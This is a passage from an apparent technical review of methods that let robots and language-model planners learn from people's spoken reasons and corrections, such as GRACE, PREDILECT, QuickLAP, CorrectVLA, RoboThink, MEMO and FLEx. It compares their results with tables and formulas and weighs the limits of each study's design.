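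Doğan and colleagues tested the network on pictures that it hadn't seen in training. For comparison, they trained a similar autoencoder that corrected the language model's scores without any reasons. The table gives the RMSE for each language model, with the correlation between predicted and human scores in brackets:

| Language model | Raw scores | Corrected without reasons | Corrected with reasons |
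|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 1.30 (0.25) | 1.22 (0.45) | 1.08 (0.56) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.59 (0.15) | 1.28 (0.34) | 1.09 (0.55) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.37 (0.20) | 1.23 (0.44) | 1.08 (0.56) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.39 (0.26) | 1.22 (0.46) | 1.08 (0.57) |
| GPT-4o | 1.37 (0.34) | 1.21 (0.47) | 1.09 (0.57) |

Correction reduces GPT-4o's error by 0.28 in total, and 0.16 of that comes from recalibration, which doesn't use any reasons. For example, if a language model consistently rates mopping a point too high, a network trained on human scores can learn to subtract that point. The effect is clearest for FLAN-T5. Its raw scores have a correlation of 0.25 with people's scores but a concordance of only 0.08. Concordance is a stricter measure because it also drops when predictions are too high overall or too close together. Correction without reasons raises the correlation to 0.45 and the concordance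 to 0.42, so most of the mismatch in level and spread is gone.

The raw-score column covers all of MANNERSDB+, while the corrected column leaves out anyone whose reason mentioned none of the seven subjects. On the full dataset, GRACE with GPT-4o has an RMSE of 1.10 and a correlation of 0.52. The difference in samples therefore hardly affects the error, but it accounts for some of the rise in correlation.

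For a well-calibrated prediction with correlation $r$, the RMSE is about $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's scores. GRACE's RMSE of 1.09 and correlation of 0.57 therefore give a $\sigma$ of about 1.33. A network that Doğan and colleagues trained on descriptions of the scenes, with no language model, had an RMSE of 1.21 and a correlation of 0.42, which gives the same $\sigma$. Always predicting the overall average would thus give an RMSE of roughly 1.33, slightly lower than raw GPT-4o's. GRACE accounts for about a third of the variation in people's scores with reasons ($0.57^2 \approx 0.32$) and a little over a fifth without them.

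After recalibration, all five language models have nearly the same error, although Llama 8B starts out much worse than the others. This helps a household that wants to run a small model on the robot itself. The language model also seems to contribute little once a few thousand annotations are available for training, since the network based on scene descriptions had the same error as the recalibrated GPT-4o. A version of the network that received only the reason, with no predicted scores, would show how much the language model contributes, but Doğan and colleagues don't report one.

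### What the test leaves open

Most of the doubts about GRACE are inferences from the design of the test, because nobody has reported the experiments that would settle them.

Most importantly, the reasons came from the same people whose scores the network had to predict, and these people wrote them to explain those scores. Someone who writes "far too close" has almost certainly just given some low scores. A parent's reason also reveals what the parent thinks, so using it is legitimate. But a parent who has just explained why the robot shouldn't vacuum doesn't need a network to predict a low score for vacuuming. The reason becomes useful when it changes the robot's predictions about things the parent hasn't mentioned, such as mopping now or vacuuming during tomorrow's nap. Researchers could test this by asking people for a reason about one action and predicting their scores for the other eight,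 or by using a reason from one scene to predict the same person's scores in another.

The network's only information about the scene is also the language model's nine scores, which leave out almost everything in it. When someone writes that there is a child next to the robot, the sentence may improve the prediction only because it supplies a fact missing from the scores. In that case, the robot could have got the same help from its own camera without asking anyone.

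Shuffling the reasons would show which explanation is right. Pairing each person's scores with the reason of a random other person in the dataset should eliminate the gain if the content of the reasons matters at all. Shuffling reasons only among people who looked at the same picture would preserve most of the facts about the scene but remove the personal part. Doğan and colleagues report neither control.

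*StARS* has some indirect evidence about the personal part. Ozbey and colleagues, several of them from the Cambridge laboratory behind GRACE, argue that earlier methods don't explicitly model how different people prefer different actions in identical conditions. Their own method works like a film recommendation service and uses no reasons at all. In its simplest form, it predicts the score that person $u$ gives to action $a$ in scene $i$ as

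$$\hat{y}_{u,i,a} = (p_u \odot q_i)^{\top} r_a + b_u + b_i + b$$

Here $p_u$, $q_i$ and $r_a$ are lists of learned numbers for the person, the scene and the action, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The term $b_u$ captures how generous the person generally is, $b_i$ does the same for the scene, and $b$ is a constant. The full system adds a description of the scene.

On MANNERSDB+, the best network given only scenes had an RMSE of 1.26 and a correlation of 0.31. When it was also given the rater's identity, these became 1.09 and 0.57, the same figures that GRACE reached with GPT-4o and reasons. The match is partly a coincidence, because the tests differ. Ozbey and colleagues split the data by annotation, so the training set can include other people's scores for a test picture, and they average the results for each action separately. Even so, the rater's identity seems to help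 about as much as their reason. A good part of what GRACE learns from reasons could therefore be general leanings, such as a dislike of having the robot nearby, which could also be learned from the person's past scores. Unlike past scores, a reason can be used the first time the robot meets someone.

The results also cover every scene in the dataset, although GRACE is supposed to correct scores only in uncertain ones. The gain could well be larger there, since the robot can learn from a reason which side of a disagreement the person is on. Doğan and colleagues don't report a separate figure for uncertain scenes, or how the complete system performs when the gate decides which scores to correct. The raw scores that the gate leaves uncorrected are probably a weak point, since GPT-4o's error of 1.28 in truly certain scenes is worse than the 1.21 that recalibration achieved across all scenes.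 Recalibrating every score wouldn't require asking anyone a question, so it would make sense to do that first and use reasons only for the errors that remain.

Finally, the method wasn't tested on a robot. People rated still pictures, and the reasons were already in the dataset, whereas a robot would have to ask for them, wait and understand the reply. Doğan and colleagues name trials on a robot as their next step, but later work from the laboratory has stayed with simulated scenes. *Mind the Context* (Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) predicts scores from images of homes and offices without using reasons. The setting matters because cleaning that is fine in a living room can disrupt a meeting. The system splits each image into separate views of the room and the people in it, and it retrains on stored examples of earlier rooms so that learning about an office doesn't erase what it learned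 about the home. This addresses the missing scene information, but it can't explain why two people in the same room disagree.

### Reasons for preferring one movement to another

GRACE applies a reason to a set of scores for one moment. Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, use reasons to train a robot's behaviour over time. They start from preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a person watches two clips of a robot and picks the better one. A reward model learns to give every moment of behaviour a number, so that the preferred clip tends to have the higher total. If the totals are $R_A$ and $R_B$, the model's probability that the person prefers clip A is

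$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

For example, totals of 2 and 1 give 0.73. The robot then learns by trial and error to collect as much of this reward as it can.

A choice between two clips has the same weakness as "not now", because it doesn't show what made the difference. The robot in the better clip may have moved more slowly, kept further away from people or got closer to its goal. PREDILECT therefore lets people add a sentence about why they chose as they did, and processes it in three steps:

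1. GPT-4 receives the sentence and a list of features, which in the main experiment were speed, distance to people and distance to the goal. For each feature that the person mentions, it reports whether they were pleased and whether the value was high or low.
2. A program searches the preferred clip for the stretch where that feature was highest or lowest.
3. When the reward model trains on the person's choice, extra terms in the loss push its reward up for stretches the person liked and down for stretches they disliked.

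If someone is glad that the robot kept its distance from people, the stretch where it was furthest from them gets a higher reward.

Holk and colleagues first tested this with a program in place of the person. On two standard simulated tasks, the robot learned faster from 200 comparisons with reasons than from 400 comparisons alone, even though 10% of the program's choices were wrong. In one task, making a simulated cheetah run, the reason was always about forward speed. That is nearly the whole aim of the task, so the reasons almost told the robot its goal. Reasons were also a poor replacement for choices. With reasons alone, the cheetah's total reward was 635 after 200 queries and 968 after 400, compared with 2,378 after 200 queries with both choices and reasons.

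In the second test, 40 people each compared 20 pairs of clips in which a simulated robot moved past three people to reach a star, and half of the participants could also explain their choices. The robot trained with explanations reached a reward of just over 0.8, and the one trained without them reached about 0.6. This is a cleaner comparison than GRACE's in one way, because both groups began with the same pairs of clips and the network had to produce new behaviour instead of recovering the scores behind a reason. But people who expect to explain a choice may choose more carefully, which alone could account for some of the difference. Each group's 400 answers also went into a shared reward model, so the robot learned the group's overall preferences, and the parent's would be only a small part of those.

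Participants who had a preference gave a reason for it 61% of the time. GPT-4 interpreted these reasons, and it agreed with a human labeller on the feature in 86% of cases, on whether the person was pleased in 77%, and on high or low in 80%. The unrounded percentages correspond to 30, 27 and 28 out of 35, so the check may have covered as few as 35 cases. These figures are well below the 95.28% for GRACE's labels, probably in part because GRACE also gets credit for every subject correctly left at 0.

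About 12% of the time, GPT-4 reported something the person never mentioned. These mistakes are more harmful than omissions because PREDILECT can still learn from the person's choice when GPT-4 misses a feature, but an invented feature trains the robot on a reason nobody gave. Holk and colleagues found that many errors fitted the prompt's general description of the robot's task, which GPT-4 had apparently used to fill in what people might have meant. It misread speed most often, perhaps because going faster helps the robot reach its goal while going slower makes people feel safer.

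GRACE and PREDILECT can use a reason only if its subject is on a list somebody wrote in advance. A sleeping baby is on neither list, though GRACE can record that someone is busy. Several newer methods avoid such lists. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) lets people attach an optional reason to a preference, as PREDILECT does, but uses a language model with fixed weights to convert the whole sentence into a list of numbers. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people name the qualities they are comparing in two clips and pick a winner for each quality. To invent an example, one clip could win on "quiet" and lose on "thorough". The reward model takes the quality's name as an input, so a single model can score the same movement differently for each quality.

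*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses fixed labels. People explain their preferences with tags such as "safety", "smoothness" or "predictability", and the reward model learns to predict both the tags and the preferences. Tags can't express much, but people can check them. If GRACE's seven numbers indicated "people available" after the parent had mentioned the sleeping baby, the parent could spot the mistake on a screen and fix it. This would be much harder with several hundred numbers from a language model.

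## Turning a spoken correction into a changed robot plan or movement

GRACE's network returns corrected scores, and PREDILECT's reward model shapes a robot's behaviour over many rounds of training. Neither makes a robot act differently in the minute after someone speaks. For that, the sentence has to change something the robot is already using, and there are four places where it can do so:

| What changes | What the sentence becomes | A mistake it can fix |
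|---|---|---|
| The text plan | new information for the planner to read | searching for a bottle that someone has already picked up |
| The robot's program | rewritten code | letting go of a box above the shelf |
| The weights of a cost function | more or less weight on a listed feature | passing too close to traffic cones in order to stay in lane |
| The motor command | a short push added to the arm's movement | stopping two centimetres short of a cup |

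A system's designers normally choose the place in advance. A person talking to the robot usually doesn't know which place they chose, and this causes problems in several of the experiments below.

### The text plan

A language model planner works from text, so the easiest way to correct it is to give it more text. Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, do this for a robot that has failed at something physical. They used two robots to collect rubbish from a mock home: one with an arm, which picks things up, and a small one that carries them away in a box. The system works as follows:

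1. The planner, OpenAI's o3, chooses one action at a time: drive somewhere, detect an object, pick it up, put it down, or ask for help. After each action it receives only "success" or "failure".
2. After a failure, the planner can try again or ask for help. If it asks, it writes a request to a remote operator and stops planning.
3. The operator takes control of the robot through a headset and does the job.
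4. The operator reports the result in words, for example that the robot has picked up the towel and put it on the other robot. The planner reads the report and plans the next action from there.

The report matters because the operator, not the planner, changed the room. If nobody mentions the towel, the planner may send the robot to look for it.

Twelve people tried the system, with six pieces of rubbish to collect in 25 minutes. The robots collected none when they worked alone, 1.6 on average when they could ask for help, and 2.7 when a person steered them throughout. Working alone, the robot would drop an object without noticing and then search for it repeatedly. The difference between 1.6 and 2.7 wasn't statistically significant, but with only twelve people, that is weak evidence that asking for help works as well as constant steering. For objects that were hard to grasp or detect, such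 as crumpled paper, the robots averaged 0.66 when they could ask for help and 1.5 when steered throughout.

Hasegawa and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the report from that of the physical help. An operator who picks up a bottle and puts it in the box has nearly collected a piece of rubbish before the planner reads the report. A fourth condition, in which operators helped but reported nothing, would show how much the reports contribute. Hasegawa and colleagues attribute the poor results with difficult objects partly to participants who answered a request for help by typing instructions instead of steering the robot, which hints at the limits of words. New text can correct a planner that has the wrong facts or order of steps, but it doesn't help a robot pick up paper that its camera software can't detect.

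### The robot's program

When the planner writes code, a person's correction can change how the robot carries out a step as well as which step comes next. Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, built a system called ARCHITECT in which a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes a program from ready-made tools for tasks such as detecting objects, choosing a grip and moving the arm. The robot runs the program and records each step. If something goes wrong, a person says what to do differently, and the model uses the correction and the record to find the faulty part of the program and rewrite it.

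One participant watched the robot release a box of pasta above a shelf and told it to "keep moving down until the pasta box is touching the shelf". The model turned this into four steps:

1. Move the hand to roughly the right place above the shelf.
2. Move down by at most 25 centimetres, and stop as soon as the force on the hand reaches about 5 newtons.
3. Open the gripper.
4. Move the hand back and up.

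The code implements "until" as a test on a force reading, so the participant never had to estimate a height. The same code works for a higher or lower shelf, even if the robot's depth camera gives the wrong shelf position.

Chen and colleagues compared corrections from a human expert with corrections from a vision-language model. Each task allowed up to five corrected attempts, followed by ten test runs of the final program. Over eight tasks, the programs succeeded in 65 of 80 runs with the human's corrections and 30 of 80 with the model's. Both kinds of correction worked equally well on two simple tasks, putting a banana on a plate and a block in a basket. But on three harder ones (moving two foods into a bowl, taking bread out of a cluttered box, and finding a banana under a cloth), the human's corrections led to 23 successes out of 30 and the model's to none. Chen and colleagues think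 that people can see things the model misses in camera images, such as the gap between a held object and the surface below it, and know things about objects that images don't show. Their example is "close the gripper slowly so the baseball doesn't slip". On the baseball task, the programs succeeded in all ten runs after the human's corrections and in four after the model's.

They also compared ARCHITECT with $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model that received no corrections and which succeeded in 29 of 80 runs. Only ARCHITECT had an expert's help, so this isn't a fair test of programs against learned controllers. Even without that help, $\pi_{0.5}$ did better on the two simple tasks, succeeding in 19 of 20 runs compared with ARCHITECT's 15.

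Rewriting a program can fix any mistake whose correction the available tools can express, but most of ARCHITECT's remaining failures came from inside the tools, especially the one that chooses where to grip an object. The program is also the most transparent of the four places, because anyone who understands a little code can check that "until it is touching" became a force test.

### The weights of a cost function

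Some planners compare possible movements by adding up costs and rewards. In a simple version, the robot takes the path with the highest total reward, $\theta^\top \Phi$, where $\Phi$ lists the path's features, such as distance from traffic cones and position in the lane, and $\theta$ gives the weight of each. Sharma and colleagues changed such a planner's costs with sentences alone. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a sentence with a physical correction, such as a tug on the steering wheel of a self-driving car.

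A tug alone has the same weakness as "not now". Pulling the car away from a cone also takes it off the centre of its lane, and perhaps closer to a puddle. A system that learns only from the tug adjusts the weights of all three features. QuickLAP uses two calls to a language model to work out which of them the driver meant. The first call marks the features that the sentence is about, which is the job of $f$ in the formula from Sumers and colleagues. The second proposes a change $\mu_i$ to each weight, along with a confidence. QuickLAP then changes the weight of feature $i$ by

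$$\Delta\theta_i = \frac{s_i\,(v_i\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i)}{s_i + v_i}$$

where $\Delta\Phi_i$ is how much the tug changed the feature. The number $s_i$ controls how freely the weight can move, and it is large for marked features and tiny for the rest. The number $v_i$ is small when the language model is confident and large when it isn't.

Suppose a tug raises the cone feature by 1 and lowers the lane feature by 1. With $s = 1$ for both, learning from the tug alone would raise the cone weight by 1 and lower the lane weight by 1, so the car would keep to its lane less strictly. Now suppose the driver also says "Stay away from the cones". In this invented example, the model proposes $\mu = 2$ for the cones with $v = 0.25$, and the cone weight rises by $(0.25 + 2)/1.25 = 1.8$. The sentence doesn't mention the lane, so its $s$ is only 0.01 and its weight barely changes. If the driver had said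 "Be careful" instead, the model might have marked both features and proposed a change of 0.5 for the cones and none for the lane, with $v = 4$ for each. The weights would then change by +0.9 and −0.8, close to the +1 and −1 from the tug alone.

On a simulated road with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.59 with tugs alone, 0.30 when the sentence only marked the relevant features, and 0.08 with the full method. A version that left the tug out of the formula but still described it to the language model did about as well, so the tug's direct contribution was small.

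When 15 non-experts drove the simulator with a real steering wheel, however, the full method had a lower error than either sentences or tugs alone. Some participants said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any feature on the list. One told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. Neither kind of mistake did much damage, because the formula relies on the tug when the language model's confidence is low and on the sentence when it is high. Participants also found QuickLAP easier to understand than learning from tugs alone, though not significantly easier to use. But Abi Nader and colleagues showed participants the behaviour to teach, so the study doesn't test how well the method learns what a driver personally wants.

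The sentence also takes effect later than the tug. Recording, transcription and the two calls together took roughly three to six seconds. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 40 to 80 metres in that time, so the tug deals with the present cone and the sentence affects how the car approaches later ones.

The sentence explains the tug only in a limited sense, although Abi Nader and colleagues describe the tug as the "what" and the sentence as the "why". "Stay away from the cones" identifies the feature that matters but doesn't explain why cones matter. New weights can only fix a bad trade-off between listed features, so a driver who is worried about road workers can't teach the car to slow down for workers where there are no cones unless someone has put workers on the list.

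### The motor command

Vision-language-action models have no text plan, program or list of weights for a person to edit. When these models fail repeatedly, people usually record new demonstrations and retrain them. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) look for a remedy that takes less work and can be used on a frozen policy, a trained robot controller whose weights stay the same when someone corrects it.

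They began by finding out how such controllers fail. They ran two of them, OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$, on 90 simulated household tasks that neither had trained on. One annotator then watched the failures and sorted every instruction that had failed at least once into one of four types:

| Type of failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | takes the bowl in the middle of the image, when "the middle bowl" means the middle of the row on the table | 47% | 50% |
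| Perception failure | takes a can when asked for the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | reaches for the right object but stops short or pushes too weakly | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | finishes the first part of a task and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

In execution misalignment, the controller has the right target and the right plan, and only the size of a movement is wrong. Kwon and colleagues expected that a small push could fix this type and no other. Their method, CorrectVLA, applies the push in four steps:

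1. A person watches a failed attempt once and writes a sentence, such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds".
2. A language model, GPT-5 mini, turns the sentence into an axis, a direction, a size and a time window. Here the result is $(z, -1, \text{more}, [1.0, 2.0])$, where $z$ is the vertical axis and $-1$ means down. A longer sentence can produce several of these.
3. The size word becomes a fraction of the largest step the controller can command. "Slightly" covers 0.3 to 0.5, "more" 0.5 to 0.8, and "much" 0.8 to 1.0, and the language model picks a value in the range.
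4. On the next attempt, a program adds the push to the controller's own command, so that $a_t^{\text{corr}} = a_t + \delta_t$. The bias $\delta_t$ starts from zero at one second, rises to its full size and returns to zero at two seconds.

If the language model outputs 0.6 and the controller is already commanding a downward movement of 0.1, the arm moves down at 0.7 when the push is strongest. After two seconds, the push ends and the controller alone moves the arm again. The push only has to bring the arm to a position from which the controller can finish the task.

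In simulation, Kwon and colleagues used $\pi_{0.5}$ and reran only the failed attempts. On the 40 tasks the model had trained on, corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures, raising the success rate from 93.1% to 96.3%. On the 90 new tasks, they recovered 33 of 328, raising the rate from 27.1% to 34.4%. Most of those 328 failures were of types that a push can't fix. The corrections were meant for the 64 failures that came from instructions in the execution misalignment group, and they recovered about half of these, even though Kwon and colleagues wrote corrections for only four of the group's 13 instructions.

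These figures make the method look better than it is in two ways. A controller that is partly random will sometimes succeed on a second try without any help, and Kwon and colleagues didn't run plain second tries for comparison. Repeating only failures also hides any harm to attempts that would have succeeded. If the controller fails with probability $p$, the push rescues a share $\rho$ of the failures and it spoils a share $\beta$ of the successes, then using it on every attempt changes the success rate by

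$$\Delta = p\,\rho - (1-p)\,\beta$$

Kwon and colleagues measured this for one task, putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. Without correction, the controller succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts. When they replayed the correction on all 50, it fixed 5 of the 9 failures but caused 8 of the 41 successes to fail, leaving 38 successes. At those rates, the correction would increase total successes only if the controller failed more than about 26% of the time without it, and it failed 18% of the time. A household could wait until a failure to apply the correction, but then something has to detect the failure and the task has to allow a second try, which it doesn't if the robot has dropped a glass.

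The method did much better on a real arm, where the error was large and nearly always the same. Kwon and colleagues took a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ that picked up and placed objects with 95% success, then moved the robot's base, which made the controller miss most of its grasps. For each failing run of ten trials, they spent 40 to 80 seconds writing one correction and used it on every trial in the run. With familiar objects, success rose from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions. With a new object, it rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 out of 30, as the taxonomy predicts, because the controller stopped after at most one step.

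The real-arm result is strong evidence that one sentence can compensate for a repeated error. But a fixed offset, measured once after the move, might have worked as well, so the result doesn't show that the sentence has to come from a person who is good at judging movements. Kwon and colleagues list a test against a fixed offset among the comparisons they didn't make. They also wrote all the corrections themselves, so nobody yet knows whether a parent could write them.

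Kwon and colleagues tested whether a model could replace the person. GPT-5 mini watched the same videos and had up to ten attempts per failure to supply the axis, direction, size and time window. It fixed none of the failures. The same model parsed the human sentences without difficulty, so the problem was judging the movement, not following the format. They conclude that the person contributes a sense of how far the arm missed and when.

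### Correcting the goal and the movement together

About 70% of the failing instructions in Kwon and colleagues' tests needed a different target, which an added push can't provide. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the controller two separate channels, one for what to do and one for how to move. A vision-language model, normally Claude Opus 5.5, watches the robot and writes to both. The person talks only to this model, for example saying "the milk, not the butter" after the robot has started.

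When the robot is pursuing the wrong goal, the model writes a new instruction. This works badly on its own, because the controller learned to follow instructions from ordinary starting positions, not from partway through another task. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues replaced a wrong task with the right one after the robot had carried out three short blocks of movement. One controller then completed the right task in 7% of attempts, and another in 20%. RoboThink therefore has the robot first undo its movements by repeating its past commands in reverse order and in the opposite direction, with the gripper open. The robot then follows the new instruction. This raised the success rates to 91% and 100%.

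The timing of the undo also matters. Sometimes the robot had misheard the request, and only the watching model had the correct one. The robot succeeded in 56% of attempts when it waited to undo until the model reported that it was doing the wrong task, and in 96% when it also undid as soon as the model replaced the misheard instruction. But undoing after every new instruction was harmful when the model had only reworded a request that the robot was already carrying out.

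Reversing the commands returns the arm to where it was, but doesn't restore everything around it. It can't pour milk back into a carton, and opening the gripper drops whatever the robot is holding. Zhang and colleagues tested misheard and changed requests only with an arm that moved accurately. If something were pushing the arm to the left, it would keep pushing during the undo, and the arm would end up further left than where it began.

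The movement channel is for that kind of fault. Zhang and colleagues added a small unknown offset, which they call a drift, to every command. Every few blocks of movement, the watching model receives recent images and a table comparing commanded and actual motion in centimetres and degrees. It estimates the drift on each axis, and a fixed template turns the estimate into text such as "push right, slightly".

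An ordinary controller can't use this text. When Zhang and colleagues added it to the instruction, success under a random drift fell from 42% to 16%, and the controller responded in the same way to feedback with the opposite meaning. Even without drift, adding a meaningless 38-word note reduced success from 96% to 51%. They therefore trained the part of the controller that produces movements to read the feedback separately from the instruction. The training examples paired the controller's planned movements with versions corrected for the drift the model had estimated. In half of the examples, they replaced the feedback with a description of a different drift and changed the target movement to match, so the controller had to read the feedback to produce the right movement.

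After this training, success rose from 42% to 84% under a random drift and from 9% to 87% under a constant one. It fell from 96% to 89% when there was no drift, because the model sometimes reported one anyway. The controller also reversed its adjustment when it received the opposite feedback. This is better evidence than the success rates that the words determine the movement, and most systems for spoken correction could use the same check.

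Zhang and colleagues also tried subtracting the estimated drift directly from the untrained controller's commands, which is very close to what CorrectVLA does. This succeeded in 84% of attempts under the constant drift and 93% under the random one, so most of the benefit came from a good estimate. The trained channel is useful mainly when nobody knows exactly how the controller's commands relate to the fault.

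A model could judge movements here, while GPT-5 mini failed completely in CorrectVLA. This is partly because the model here is stronger, but probably more because the table it read showed the errors. An open model that couldn't see images and read only the table still reached 78% and 76% under the two drifts. With a drift, the arm doesn't go where the controller sends it, so the error appears in the table as a number. In Kwon and colleagues' failures, the arm presumably went where the controller sent it, but that was the wrong place. The table would show nothing unusual, and someone would still have to judge from the video how far the hand was from the cup.

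### How to move and why

Corrections to motor commands are instructions that explain almost nothing. "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" covers a single second of movement and doesn't mention cups, tables or the person's aims. This fits the finding of Sumers and colleagues that instructions are best when the listener has little autonomy. CorrectVLA's robot has almost none, because it repeats the same task and needs the same adjustment each time. But the finding comes from isolated choices, and Sumers and colleagues point out that tasks with many steps may call for instructions at several levels of abstraction. For example, "put the bowl in the drawer" and "move down more" are both instructions, but neither is useful to a controller that needs the other.

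Suppose a family replaces its kitchen table with a lower one, and the robot's hand stops short of every cup. Telling it to "move down more" fixes this as long as each reach takes about the same time. If the robot then reaches for a plate on the far side of the table, the added downward movement may come too early. "The table is lower now" explains the problem with the cups and would also apply to the plate, but CorrectVLA can't represent it, because it can only represent a correction as an axis, a direction, a size and a time. ARCHITECT could use the explanation by measuring the table again or moving the hand down until it touches something.

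A reason can also determine how long an instruction should apply. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the watching model detected that the arm's errors had the same sign in two successive blocks of movement and inferred a constant offset. If the offset is constant, "push right, slightly" stays correct until the next check. In another test, the drift reversed halfway through the task. Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to the model's prompt saying that the drift might change, and the robot then succeeded in 71% of attempts, compared with 9% for the controller alone.

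In the pasta box correction, the participant also gave a reason, saying that the robot shouldn't let go if the box was so high that it would fall. The language model rewrote the code and added a note to use it for any object and any surface whose height is uncertain, not just pasta and shelves. The reason may have helped the model generalize the rule, although it might have written the same note without it.

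The parent's "the baby is asleep" can stop the vacuuming if it is added as a new line in the text plan. In a program, it can become a condition, if the robot can detect a sleeping baby. With a cost function that includes noise, the robot can move to the far end of the house and use its quietest setting, which the parent might prefer to waiting until half past six. The explanation can't be translated directly into a command to the vacuum cleaner's motor.

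## Keeping a correction for later tasks

The parent's remark stops the vacuum cleaner on Saturday, but the baby naps again on Sunday, and the parent would rather not repeat the remark. CorrectVLA, Kwon and colleagues' method, would not help with this even for movements, because it replays its push on later attempts without the controller learning anything. A system can keep a correction by storing it as text to look up later, condensing several corrections into a summary that goes into every prompt, or training it into a model's weights. In all three cases, the hardest part is determining which later tasks the correction affects.

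### Storing corrections and looking them up

The simplest approach is to keep every correction. ARCHITECT, Chen and colleagues' program-writing system, turns each correction into a short rule or code pattern, and its language model can use the full history whenever it writes a new program. But language models get worse as their prompts get longer, so a household that corrects its robot for years will need a way to select which corrections go into the prompt.

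*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes an early way of doing this, called DROC. GPT-4 first classifies a correction as being about the plan ("you should open the drawer first") or the movement ("a little to the right"). When the task is finished, it records whatever might be useful again, such as that the robot has only one arm, or how to grip a certain handle. DROC can always retrieve notes about the robot's limits and the user's preferences. It retrieves other notes only if the new task resembles the old one in both words and images. The images matter because "open the top drawer" and "open the bottom drawer" are worded alike even if one drawer has a knob and the other a horizontal handle.

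Zha and colleagues tested planning with pairs of tasks. They corrected the robot on the first task and counted the corrections it needed on the second. With DROC's notes, the robot needed between 0 and 0.67 corrections on average, depending on the kind of knowledge involved. A version that only saved its old plans needed between 1 and 1.5. Each pair had only three trials. In the tests of movements, three of the authors gave the corrections, and they presumably knew what kinds of corrections the system could use.

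Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, pool the corrections of many people in a system called MEMO. Its "skillbook" works as follows:

1. When someone stops the robot and says what went wrong, a language model paraphrases the remark and removes details that only fit that task. An instruction to put the hand at certain coordinates to grab a handle becomes "move to the door handle".
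2. MEMO files the paraphrase under the action and the objects involved, such as "open" and "toaster". If the remark implies something more general, such as staying a safe height above the table, MEMO files that under a shared key that isn't tied to any action.
3. When the robot completes a step successfully, the language model rewrites the code for that step as a template without fixed numbers, and MEMO files that too.
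4. Before a new step, MEMO compares the step's action and object with those of each entry. The closest entries go into the prompt, and the model writes new code with them as a reference.
5. Between tasks, a language model merges entries that share a key. It removes repetition, and when remarks conflict, it drops those that disagree with code that has worked.

The comparison in the fourth step gives each entry the score

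$$r = \frac{\lambda_1 \cos(q_{\text{act}}, v_{\text{act}}) + \lambda_2 \cos(q_{\text{obj}}, v_{\text{obj}})}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}$$

where $q$ stands for the new step, $v$ for the stored entry, and the cosine is close to 1 for words with similar meanings. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the action and the object count.

Twenty people watched a simulated arm attempt 20 tabletop tasks and filled the skillbook with 224 corrections. Christie and colleagues then tested MEMO on five new tasks, such as pouring from a can, without further corrections. It succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 42% for the next-best method and about 30% with an empty skillbook. They report two different success rates, 28% and 40%, for a version of DROC that had the same corrections. At either rate, the corrections helped little without MEMO's templates and merging. Merging alone raised the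 success rate for pouring from 40% to 100%, because it removed remarks that MEMO had been retrieving for the wrong tasks.

On a real arm, MEMO succeeded 88% of the time with the skillbook from the simulation, though people could make up to five further corrections per attempt. Without merging, it succeeded 84% of the time, a difference of one run in 25. The clearer benefit of merging was that people gave fewer corrections, an average of 1.52 per attempt instead of 2.2. Christie and colleagues didn't test a skillbook that contained only code templates, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from people's words and how much from examples of working code.

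### One summary for every prompt

Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *FLEx*, avoid retrieval altogether. They condense a handful of explanations into one short text that goes in front of every question. They tested this on reasoning problems, not robot plans, but the method would apply to any language model that repeats its mistakes:

1. The model answers a set of training questions. A clustering algorithm groups its wrong answers by the model's internal state after reading each question and answer, and picks the most typical error from each group.
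2. A person writes an explanation of that error. The model then sees the question, its wrong answer and the explanation, and tries again. If it still fails, the person rewrites the explanation, and after several failures moves on to another error from the group.
3. GPT-4o mini writes 50 summaries of the explanations that worked. FLEx keeps the one whose effect on the model's internal state is most like that of the explanations themselves, giving more weight to common errors.

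Between 4 and 11 explanations were enough, and the final summary averaged 162 tokens, or roughly a paragraph. The table shows the average change in accuracy for 11 models, in percentage points, relative to asking the model to reason step by step:

| Task | FLEx | Retrieving a similar solved example | Majority vote over several answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual questions (CounterBench) | +8.7 | +5.6 | +4.0 |
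| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +1.5 | +3.2 | +3.6 |
| Following an instruction while reasoning (ReasonIF) | +11.8 | +8.1 | +0.1 |

FLEx did best where the models kept making the same kind of mistake. Errors in school arithmetic probably have less in common, so a general reminder helps less than a similar worked example or a second attempt.

The summary has to come from good explanations. When GPT-4o mini wrote the explanations and nobody checked them, accuracy fell on all three tasks, by 8.3 points in mathematics. Avsian and colleagues take this as evidence for the checking step, but the comparison also replaced human writers with a model, which may explain part of the difference. Summaries of the correct solutions, with no explanation of the error, made almost no difference on two tasks and reduced accuracy in mathematics by 2.1 points. Putting all the explanations into the prompt without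 condensing them raised accuracy on the counterfactual questions by 2.2 points but lowered it on the other two tasks.

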